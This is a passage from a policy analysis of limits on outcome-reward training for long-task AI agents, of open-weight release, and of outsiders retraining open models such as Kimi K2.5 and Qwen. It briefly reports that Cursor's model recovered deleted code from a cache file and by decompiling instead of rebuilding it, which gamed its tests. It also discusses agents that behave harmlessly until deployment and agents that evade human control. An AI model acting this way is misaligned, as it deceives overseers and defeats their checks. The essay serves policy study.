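The fourth premise can fail in two ways. If outcome training on long tasks is harmless whoever does it, the developer had no reason to avoid it. If it becomes dangerous only at a scale that outsiders do not reach, or if the agents they train are too specialised to threaten human control, the limit is worthwhile and releasing the model does not undo it. Bengio and colleagues think that specialised agents might operate safely if their limited knowledge makes the risk of losing control small enough.

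### Catching the agent afterwards

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have relied on measures of computation because larger pretraining runs need so much scarce hardware and energy that regulators can see which companies are conducting them. An outsider who retrains a published model skips pretraining. Osogami adds that much of an agent's reasoning ability can come from computation during use, which a threshold on training computation does not count.

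Other rules would apply to the finished agent, whoever trained it. Osogami would limit the number of consecutive actions an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they knew that sequences of up to T − 1 carried very low risk. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency directly and controlling it. If authorities could enforce such rules on every copy of a model, a developer could combine a training-objective limit with open release. Enforcement is hardest when users run downloaded weights on private machines, because they can remove any software that counts the agent's actions.

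### Published weights cannot be recalled

A developer can close a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, but it cannot withdraw published weights. The limit therefore holds only if at least one of the five premises fails for as long as copies exist, and a model that is too expensive for outsiders to retrain this year may be affordable in three years. If the chance that someone succeeds were 5% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one success in ten years would be about 40%.

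A released model can also become less of a concern over time. Alongside the access effect, Pilz and colleagues describe a "performance effect", in which falling costs raise the performance available to those who can already afford training. An old released model then stands out less, and defenders may have much stronger systems. The irreversibility of release therefore matters most for a model that is well ahead of anything else the public can download.

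A developer that waits can still publish a model later but cannot undo publishing it, which is a reason to wait while the risk is uncertain and researchers are still learning about it. Waiting also has drawbacks, and Cohen acknowledged that open models help academics understand how these systems work. In mid-2026 the AI newsletter Interconnects predicted that the US government would ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open-weight models, and called any such ban a big mistake. A delay also improves safety less if another developer publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

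## The case for limits without controls on release

Some people accept that nobody can recall published weights but still think limiting the leading developers is worthwhile. They argue that the danger comes mainly from the few largest training runs, so limiting those runs removes most of it even if outsiders later retrain a released model. Defenders of open models make a separate case that the harm restricting release does to research, competition and privacy outweighs the reduction in risk. Their case doesn't depend on any limit working.

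### Limits on the largest developers

The best-developed defences of partial limits concern computing power, not reward. Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders on computation stay ahead even as costs fall, because lower costs let them train stronger models too. These companies therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first, such as exploiting software flaws or evading human control. Their spending has also grown faster than others'. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of computing power would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

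That time is valuable only if someone uses it to prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment before weaker developers catch up, and leading companies could use their stronger models to find software flaws before others exploit them. Such preparation works less well in fields that favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

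The same reasoning applies to outcome reward on long tasks. A leading developer has the strongest models and the most chips, so its agents would probably be the most dangerous. Outsiders usually have fewer chips and narrower aims, like the customers who trained OpenAI's models to write kernels or handle medical billing. Anyone who reasons this way rejects the fourth premise of the opposing argument, that an outsider's agent would carry the risk the limit was meant to avoid.

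However, the reasoning assumes that people can use only the models they can afford to train. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption and acknowledge that publishing a model's parameters lets others avoid the cost of training it, and that this cannot be undone. They advise leading developers to share parameters only with responsible researchers. Their argument therefore supports a limit without release controls only when the released models are well behind the best ones. If a developer kept to its limit but published its strongest model, outsiders would start their own training from a frontier model.

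Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use pretraining computation as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer study. They leave out fine-tuning because it usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring every instance would be impractical. Heim and Koessler do not deny that outsiders can make a model more dangerous, and they cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. By that estimate, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, could perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler's figures date from 2024, before developers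 moved so much of their training to reinforcement learning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes to cap retraining of any model that predates the agreement at 10²³ operations, and to forbid new training runs above 10²⁴. Its drafters counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10²⁴ and accept that nobody can stop people using those with public weights. They think it feasible to prevent large modifications, so they in effect reject the fifth premise, that nothing catches the agent or its training afterwards. Inspectors would monitor runs from 10²² operations, which 16 NVIDIA H100 chips could complete in about a week. The same chips would reach the 10²³ cap in about ten weeks, so enforcement would depend on finding quite small groups of chips. Few other proposals go this far. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares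 eight schemes for verifying or enforcing international limits, and only one sets a numerical cap on training after pretraining.

Amodei has defended a limit on the leading AI developers partly because it would leave others unconstrained. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei, who signed it, wrote on X that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", including makers of open-weight models. He does not claim that those catching up are harmless, and he supports testing open models as they approach the frontier. Such a limit could exempt followers only temporarily. If they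 were six months behind and the leaders halved their speed, the followers would catch up in a year, and the limit would then have to cover them too.

### When small sources of risk cancel the gain

A limit on developers can reduce risk even if outsiders do the restricted training on released models. Suppose, as an invented example, that long-horizon outcome training by one leading developer carries a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period. Each outsider who gives a released model the same kind of training adds a 0.1% chance, independently of the others. If 50 outsiders would do this whatever the developer did, a limit that stopped the developer would lower the total risk from 14.4% to 4.9%.

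When the number of outsiders is the same either way, the limit always lowers the total, though the benefit shrinks as they multiply. With 3,000 of them, the total would fall only from 95.5% to 95.0%. For the gain to disappear completely, the limit itself must bring in new outsiders, such as companies that would have bought the developer's agents and now train their own. If P is the risk that the limit removes and p is the risk from each extra outsider, the gain is gone when the number of extra outsiders n satisfies

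(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − P, or n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

With P at 10%, the break-even numbers are as follows.

| Risk from each extra outsider | Extra outsiders at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 |
| 0.1% | about 105 |
| 0.01% | about 1,054 |

When both risks are small, n is roughly P divided by p. A thousand extra outsiders would therefore cancel the limit's benefit if each were a thousandth as risky as the developer, but would barely matter if each were a millionth as risky.

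The calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If an accident with the developer's agent would do 20 times as much damage as one with an outsider's, and each outsider's risk is 0.1%, the break-even number for expected damage rises from about 100 to 2,000. The calculation also treats the outsiders' risks as independent, although agents built from the same weights may share flaws. Shared flaws make it less likely that at least one agent fails, but more likely that many fail together. Nobody has measured P, p or the number of outsiders that a limit would bring in, and people dispute whether limits push work to less careful developers at all.

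### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An analyst who follows their six steps identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

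Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show that open weights have increased the risk. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Outsiders had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and the results had already harmed victims. Kapoor and colleagues thought it too late to contain the underlying image models, some of which ran on phones, but favoured action against people who distribute versions made for this purpose.

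The judgement about security flaws is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Closed models in 2026 can turn web browser flaws into working attacks, so the outcome now depends on how far open models lag behind and whether defenders get the stronger models first.

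Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of, and that they set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. A training-objective limit is largely meant to prevent such a loss of control, so their findings of low or unproven risk do not refute the case for that limit.

An analyst could still apply the six steps to that danger. The threat would be an agent that an outsider has retrained and can no longer control, and the comparison would be with agents that outsiders could build from models already public. If a similar model can already be downloaded, one more release adds little risk, even if the resulting agents are dangerous. This gives a single developer a good reason to skip release controls, but it is a poor guide to a long series of releases, because each can add little risk beyond the one before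 while the series adds a great deal.

### The US government's position in 2024

The Biden administration asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study the question. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and also used marginal risk. It counted a risk from open weights only if that risk exceeded those from closed weights, from other technology or smaller AI models, and from weights that were already public. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

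NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights. The agency wanted officials to monitor how long open models take to match closed ones, set thresholds for action, and be ready to limit access if the risks grew. It also acknowledged that waiting has a serious drawback, because evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous capability.

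NTIA used a presidential order's definition of a dual-use model, which covers models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, including evading human control through deception. A developer applying this definition would have to consider what a model could do after retraining as well as how it behaves on release. But NTIA's chapter on public safety assesses only two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA provides little evidence about the loss of control that motivates training-objective limits.

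### What restrictions on release would cost

Controls on release would most clearly hurt customers with private data. A hospital or bank that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to send its records to the model's developer, and it can fine-tune the model on those records. Giving selected researchers access to the weights would not help these customers.

Open weights also let smaller companies compete in products built on AI without paying for pretraining. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. Thinking Machines Lab built its first model, Inkling, for such companies. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the lab does not claim Inkling is the strongest model available and markets it as easy for others to adapt. A release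 control that forbade outcome training would remove part of what these customers want from an open model. However, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud providers, and Amodei argues that they shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and to repeat an experiment after a company has retired the model they used. NTIA says open weights make some safety research possible, including work on vulnerabilities and on the failure of watermarks, which mark text or images as machine-made. Some of the evidence for restricting release comes from such research, including the experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues on Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral also shows the drawback of this openness, because its developer, Mistral, distributed it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single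 party controls.

Research would survive a restriction better than the other benefits, because developers could still give vetted academics conditional access to weights, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. But developers would then choose who studies their models, and independent researchers without the right connections might not get access.

### The open-weights letter of 2026

The dispute became public in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones, and reports spread that the US government might ban Chinese models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories argue that open models spread the gains from AI, protect customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many teams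 find and repair flaws, while closed models create single points of failure. They concede that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse", but think a ban is the wrong response.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Fireworks AI sells reinforcement fine-tuning of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed later, and the list had passed 270 names by 3 August.

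Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei rejected accusations that the company wanted to shield its business from competition. In its published reply, Anthropic called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, it argued, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years to deploy. Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

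Mandatory testing is a release control, so the two sides are closer on bans than on conditions for release. The letter does not call for banning anyone from outcome training, and Anthropic does not propose limiting what outsiders may do with a model that passes testing. Testing only the released version would miss anything an outsider's training added later.

### Regulating the finished agent

A government could regulate what agents do without restricting training or release. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes on its own. The limit would apply regardless of who trained the agent or with what reward. The agent's developer or deployer would give a regulator a description of the actions the agent may take, the longest sequence of actions allowed before a person intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow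 deployment.

The count could include only actions with effects outside the agent, such as sending a command to another company's software, and ignore individual tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 50 such actions, a job that needed 200 would have to stop at least three times for a person to review it. The agent would keep its own count and, at the limit, either shut down or continue under careful supervision. Osogami prefers a limit on actions to a limit on the computation an agent uses while running, because cooperating agents could divide the computation among themselves, or an agent could reduce it by storing earlier results.

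The evidence from shorter sequences may be misleading. Osogami acknowledges that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date after its owners had deployed it, in which case good behavior over 49 actions would be weak evidence that the fiftieth is safe. He also has no solution for separate agents that end up cooperating by chance. He accepts that malicious users could get around the technical limit, so he relies on legal penalties to deter them.

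A regulator must know that the agent exists before it can apply any of this. Osogami's scheme begins with a submission, and someone who retrains downloaded weights in private can choose not to submit anything. NTIA observed that modified models are hard to monitor unless someone uploads them publicly.

Companies that host models are better placed to notice because they know which models they are running. The largest open models also need data-centre hardware, so they are harder to run privately than a model of a few billion parameters that fits on one chip. If the danger lies mainly in the most capable models, a regulator working through hosts might find many of the dangerous agents. However, hosts would have to look for them, and Tinker's terms do not require them to.

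## Agents that third parties have built on open models

By autumn 2026, at least six companies and research teams had used outcome rewards to train models released by others, and two of them sold the resulting agents as products. Most of these agents write software, because a project's own tests can be used to grade the code. Training agents for office work requires a simulated workplace and a way to judge documents, both of which are expensive to build, so fewer teams have published on it.

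### Software agents on Qwen models

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of copying from the effect of outcome reward. Most of the team worked at Nebius, a cloud-computing company. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code, and hidden tests check its repair. Before any added training, the model solved 11.4% of the problems in a single attempt. Many of its failures came from writing commands in a form that the surrounding software could not read, or from issuing several commands when only one was allowed.

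The team drew its training tasks from 21,336 bug reports in about 3,400 code repositories. It kept the 7,249 whose reference repair touched at most seven files and fewer than 500 lines, and whose tests gave the same result in all 50 runs. The first step was rejection fine-tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns only from its own successful attempts. The model tried each task ten times, and 6,548 attempts, about 9%, passed the tests. The team trained the model on those attempts, leaving out any turn with a formatting error. The model's score rose to 20.5%.

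The second step was reinforcement learning with ten rollouts per task, over more than 100 rounds, on 128 NVIDIA H200 chips. A rollout earned one point if the repair passed the tests and zero otherwise, minus a penalty that grew with every turn after the tenth. The first stage of reinforcement learning allowed 40 turns and raised the score to 35.7%. The second stage allowed 80 turns and twice as much context, dropped the tasks that the model solved easily or had never solved, and raised the score to 39.0%. Rejection fine-tuning therefore accounted for 9.1 percentage points of the total gain of 27.6, and reinforcement learning for 18.5.

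The penalty discouraged long rollouts. In the first stage, a correct repair that took 25 turns earned half a point, and one that used all 40 earned nothing. In the second stage, the agent could take 45 turns before losing half a point. Its rollouts grew much longer at this stage, which Golubev and colleagues attribute to more complex reasoning on harder tasks. The looser penalty would also encourage longer rollouts, and they did not test the two explanations separately.

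The team also tested the agent on newer bug reports, from May and June, that they had kept out of training. Its score rose from 14.5% to 35.0% on the May set and from 14.6% to 31.7% on the June set. These gains were smaller than on SWE-bench Verified. The second stage, which used longer rollouts, did not measurably change the score on either set.

At about the same time, the DeepSWE project by Luo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-32B, a smaller Alibaba model, without a stronger model to copy. In a comparison by Golubev and colleagues, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23.0% to 42.2%. The score of SkyRL-Agent, which started from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

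Other teams reached similar scores by supervised fine-tuning on examples from a stronger model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, scored 40.2%, up from 14.3% before fine-tuning. A limit on training objectives would still allow this method, but if every developer followed such a limit, there would be fewer strong agents to provide the examples.

### INTELLECT-3, from a base model

Prime Intellect, the start-up behind the prime-rl software, started from a model with much less earlier training. It took GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did all the later training itself (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*).

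That training began with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The first used about 217 billion tokens of examples, many of them containing reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The second was much smaller and taught the model to call tools and stay coherent over long tasks. Prime Intellect then ran reinforcement learning on 480 H200 chips, with 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks at every training step. The tasks covered maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. In web research, the model could search, open pages and follow links, and earned one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. In software repair, it had up to 200 turns to fix a fault, and the repository's tests determined the reward. The whole project, including trial runs, used a cluster of 512 chips for two months.

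Senghaas and colleagues compare INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air, the finished model that Z.ai made from the same base. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% against 82.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the gap was only about one point. In their introduction, the researchers also claim an advantage on agent benchmarks, but their results cover only reasoning and programming tests. These results show that an outsider can match or beat a developer's own later training on such tests, but they give little evidence of how well the model works through a long task.

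INTELLECT-3 is nevertheless the closest real case to an outsider taking a pure text predictor past its developer's limit. Prime Intellect needed only the base weights from Z.ai, but it also depended on R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. If all leading developers had kept to a limit from the start, there would have been no R1 to copy. However, R1's reasoning is now in public datasets that anyone can reuse.

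### Office work and simulated apps

Mercor sells training tasks written by experts. Its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how the company and the team behind SkyRL trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 of these tasks without doing any supervised fine-tuning first. The tasks come from management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each is set in a simulated company with dozens of PDFs, spreadsheets and slide decks, as well as email and chat. The agent can use office tools or write code, and a grader that relies partly on an AI judge scores its work.

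On APEX-Agents, Mercor's own benchmark of 480 such tasks, the share that the model completed in one attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The training tasks shared no simulated companies or prompts with the benchmark, but Mercor wrote both in the same format, so part of the gain could come from learning what its graders look for. To check, Mercor ran the trained model with different agent software that allowed only code and files, and on Terminal-Bench, a separate set of command-line tasks. The gains largely carried over to the new software, and Terminal-Bench scores also improved. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, kept more of its gain than the large one. Mercor links this to the smaller model's stronger tendency to solve problems by writing code.

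Mercor did much of the work before training. While testing the smaller model, it found that missing software packages made the agent waste many turns, that the slide tool returned an empty result even when it succeeded, and that the PDF reader garbled multi-column tables. Repairing faults like these raised the untrained model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as a full pass of training would have added on the faulty version. A buyer who only compared scores from before and after the whole project would credit the training with improvements that came from the repairs.

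Mercor had run two earlier projects with private training software. In January 2026, training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on APEX-Agents. In February, training Z.ai's 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 on about 2,000 tasks produced Applied Compute: Small, which ranked first on the benchmark's corporate law tasks and fourth overall. GLM-4.7 may have ranked well before this training, so the rankings don't measure how much the training added.

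Mercor concludes from its latest project that data matters more than the choice of algorithm. The best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points in tests on the smaller model, while the full training raised both models' scores by 10 to 12 points. Mercor sells data, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the comparison supports it only weakly because the gain from the full training includes the effect of the reinforcement learning as well as the tasks.

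In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a 32-billion-parameter agent in AppWorld, where it carries out a user's requests by sending commands to several simulated apps. Their method, LOOP, is a variant of an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Like GRPO, it has no second model for predicting scores, and it keeps a single copy of the language model in memory. The agent beat OpenAI's much larger o1 model by 9 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, which puts o1 at roughly 60% and Apple's agent near 70%. The comparison with o1 does not show how much the training improved the agent. Chen and colleagues also observed that the agent had learned to read the apps' documentation, make fewer unwarranted assumptions and recover from setbacks.

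### Coding agents sold as products

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the starting model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Next, it used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in the editor, with the same tools that customers use. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cursor added smaller rewards for communication and style, and a length penalty that was strongest on easy tasks.

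Cursor also found a way to train on rollouts longer than the model's context window. When the agent runs short of room, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, repeating this several times on hard tasks. The final reward applies to everything the agent wrote, including the summaries. Summaries that lose an essential fact tend to lead to failure, so training discourages them. A third party can therefore reward work longer than a model's context window based only on the final result.

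On CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the median fix changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench sets. CursorBench's tasks are more realistic than the public tests, but also closer to what Cursor trained for. Scores on public benchmarks rose less. In Cursor's software, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% and Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, and they scored 65.1% and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the gain there is 8.6 points over Cursor's result for the original model and 0.7 points over Moonshot's. Cursor calls the two models' results on that benchmark similar. Its figures also combine the effects of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, whereas Nebius reported the effect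 of reinforcement learning separately from that of supervised training.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working project, and the model in training has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. As the model improved, it found ways to recover the deleted code. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and read a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. The tests would have passed whether the model rebuilt the code or recovered it, but Cursor caught these cases with automated monitoring.

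Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, against 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it roughly tied with Opus 4.7 at 69.3%, but GPT-5.5 reached 82.7%. A third party's model came close to the best closed models of that spring on some coding tests, but not all.

When Cursor announced Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a developer discovered this within hours because the service's responses contained an internal name beginning with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted the omission. If Cursor had changed the name, outsiders would have had a much harder time identifying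 the starting model, which matters for any rule that depends on knowing which released model an agent came from.

In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson says Moonshot's original model accounts for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* cites a Cursor estimate that 85% of the computation for Composer 2.5 went to Cursor's own added training. If these estimates are right, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot on the first model and nearly six times as much on the second. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had taken 1% as typical of fine-tuning. Robinson had a reason to stress Cursor's share, because he was answering critics who thought it had contributed too little. The total also includes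 continued pretraining.

Cognition has built agents on open weights and has also trained agents through OpenAI's restricted service. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes how the open-weight work began with a small team and 32 H200 chips. The first project was Kevin 32B, a model for writing GPU kernels. A file-search model came next, followed by SWE-1.6 and SWE-1.7, which handle whole software tasks. Cognition says it trained the earlier SWE-1.5 on realistic coding scenarios and aimed for clean, maintainable code that also passes tests.

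The model directory LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* (2026) lists SWE-1.7, launched on 8 July 2026, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code with additional reinforcement learning. The directory's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026) lists SWE-2, launched on 10 September, as the product of reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These entries are weaker evidence than Cursor's own report. If they are right, an outsider retrained one of the strongest open models in the world and put it on sale within months of its release. The argument that outsiders will work with models well behind the frontier looks weak in this case.

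Aigazine, a news site, reports that a preview of Cognition's SWE-1.6 scored 51.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 difficult coding tasks, compared with 40.1% for SWE-1.5. The two products may differ in their starting model as well as their training, so the 11.6-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of either.

These projects have also produced knowledge that later outside developers can reuse. Golubev and colleagues found that rollouts that overran the context window often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and that an agent never penalised for looping may loop more. Many teams discard these rollouts as noise. Cursor's small trials showed no benefit from discarding them, and Mercor, which cites Cursor's result, lost 1.5 points when it tried. Mercor has published its training script and the weights of its trained models, so others can train those models further.

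### Who trained whose model

In the table, "outsider" means that the organisation that did the added training had no part in developing the starting model.

| Project | Starting model and developer | Added training | Result | Position of the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius agent (2025) | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, instruction-tuned (Alibaba) | Rejection fine-tuning, then outcome reward on 7,249 software repairs | SWE-bench Verified: 11.4% → 20.5% → 39.0% | Outsider |
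| DeepSWE (2025) | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Reinforcement learning on software repairs | SWE-bench Verified: 23.0% → 42.2%, as listed by Golubev and colleagues | Outsider |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, pretrained (Z.ai) | Two supervised rounds, then outcome reward on six kinds of task | 2025 maths competition: 88.0%, against 82.0% for Z.ai's own version | Outsider |
| Applied Compute: Small (2026) | GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | About 2,000 office tasks | Fourth overall on APEX-Agents | Outsider |
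| Mercor and SkyRL (2026) | Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | Outcome reward on 1,928 office tasks | APEX-Agents: 16.1% → 27.3% | Outsider |
| LOOP | 32-billion-parameter model | Reinforcement learning in AppWorld | 9 points above OpenAI's o1 | Not established |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Continued pretraining, then rewards for correct and well-written code | CursorBench: 36.0% → 61.3% | Outsider with a commercial arrangement |
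| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | As above, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks | SWE-bench Multilingual: 79.8%, against 73.7% for Composer 2 | Outsider with a commercial arrangement |
| SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 (2026) | Kimi K2.7-Code and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Reinforcement learning for software work | No score for the starting models | Outsider |

Cursor's position differs from that of Nebius or Prime Intellect. According to Financial Express, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, and publicly welcomed the result. Fireworks AI also generated Cursor's rollouts during training. Moonshot and Fireworks AI therefore both had a business relationship with Cursor, and either could have set conditions on the training. A developer who objected to outcome reward on long tasks could have used such a relationship to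 restrict it, but would have had no similar opportunity with a team that only downloaded the weights.

Z.ai's work on GLM-4.5-Air falls outside this category because Z.ai was training its own model, so a limit that it accepted would have covered the work. Cursor may also leave the category. SpaceX announced plans in April 2026 to buy the company, and Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cursor would be one of that model's original developers, so a limit that both partners accepted would bind them without any control on release.

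### How far the scores can be trusted

The best-known figures come from SWE-bench Verified, which has lost much of its credibility. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference repairs from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. Memorised answers would inflate the scores of both the starting model and the agent built from it, so they distort the gain less than the final score. The newer bug reports that Nebius used are a better guide, and on those the gain was 17 to 21 points.

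The starting scores are also less reliable than they look. In the comparison by Golubev and colleagues, four teams started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but reported that it solved 14.3%, 7.0%, 7.0% and 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified before training. The differences must come from the surrounding software and the way each team ran the test. A poor set-up lowers the starting score, so training that merely teaches the model to cope with the set-up looks like a large gain. Part of Nebius's improvement came about this way, since its model initially got the format of its commands wrong.

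Most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Nebius rents out computing power, Mercor sells the tasks that it credits for the improvement, and Cursor and Cognition sell the agents. Mercor and Prime Intellect have released their models and training code, so others can repeat the tests, but nobody outside Cursor can check CursorBench.

Most of the starting models were already capable agents. Kimi K2.5 could solve about two-thirds of SWE-bench Multilingual before Cursor changed it, and even the Nebius team's starting model solved 31% of SWE-bench Verified at least once in ten attempts. The results therefore show what outsiders can add to a model that its developer had already trained for agent work, but not what they could add to one released under a training-objective limit.

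## How much agency the added training gives

Cursor's added training raised its agent's score by 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark and by about 9 on a public one. Neither gain is enough to determine how much the training changed the way the agent handles long tasks in general. At least four changes could explain such a gain, and they have different consequences for a limit on training objectives.

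After the added training, the agent may make fewer errors at each step while working much as it did before. It may make better use of abilities it already had, so that an approach it used to find once in ten attempts becomes its usual one. It may have gained skill that works only in the training environment, such as familiarity with one set of tools and with what one grader accepts. Or it may have gained a general tendency to pursue goals, which would show in unrelated work and in situations where nobody had rewarded it. Several of these can be true of the same agent, but researchers can test for each.

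| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors per step | The gain follows a regular pattern as tasks get longer | Measure success at several task lengths |
| Better use of existing abilities | The original model solves the same tasks if it gets many attempts | Compare its best of many attempts with one attempt by the trained model |
| Skill confined to the environment | The gain shrinks or disappears elsewhere | Test with other tools and other graders |
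| General tendency to pursue goals | The agent persists more in unrelated work, even where a user would want it to stop | Count turns, failures to stop and unauthorised actions outside the training domain |

### Reliability over many steps

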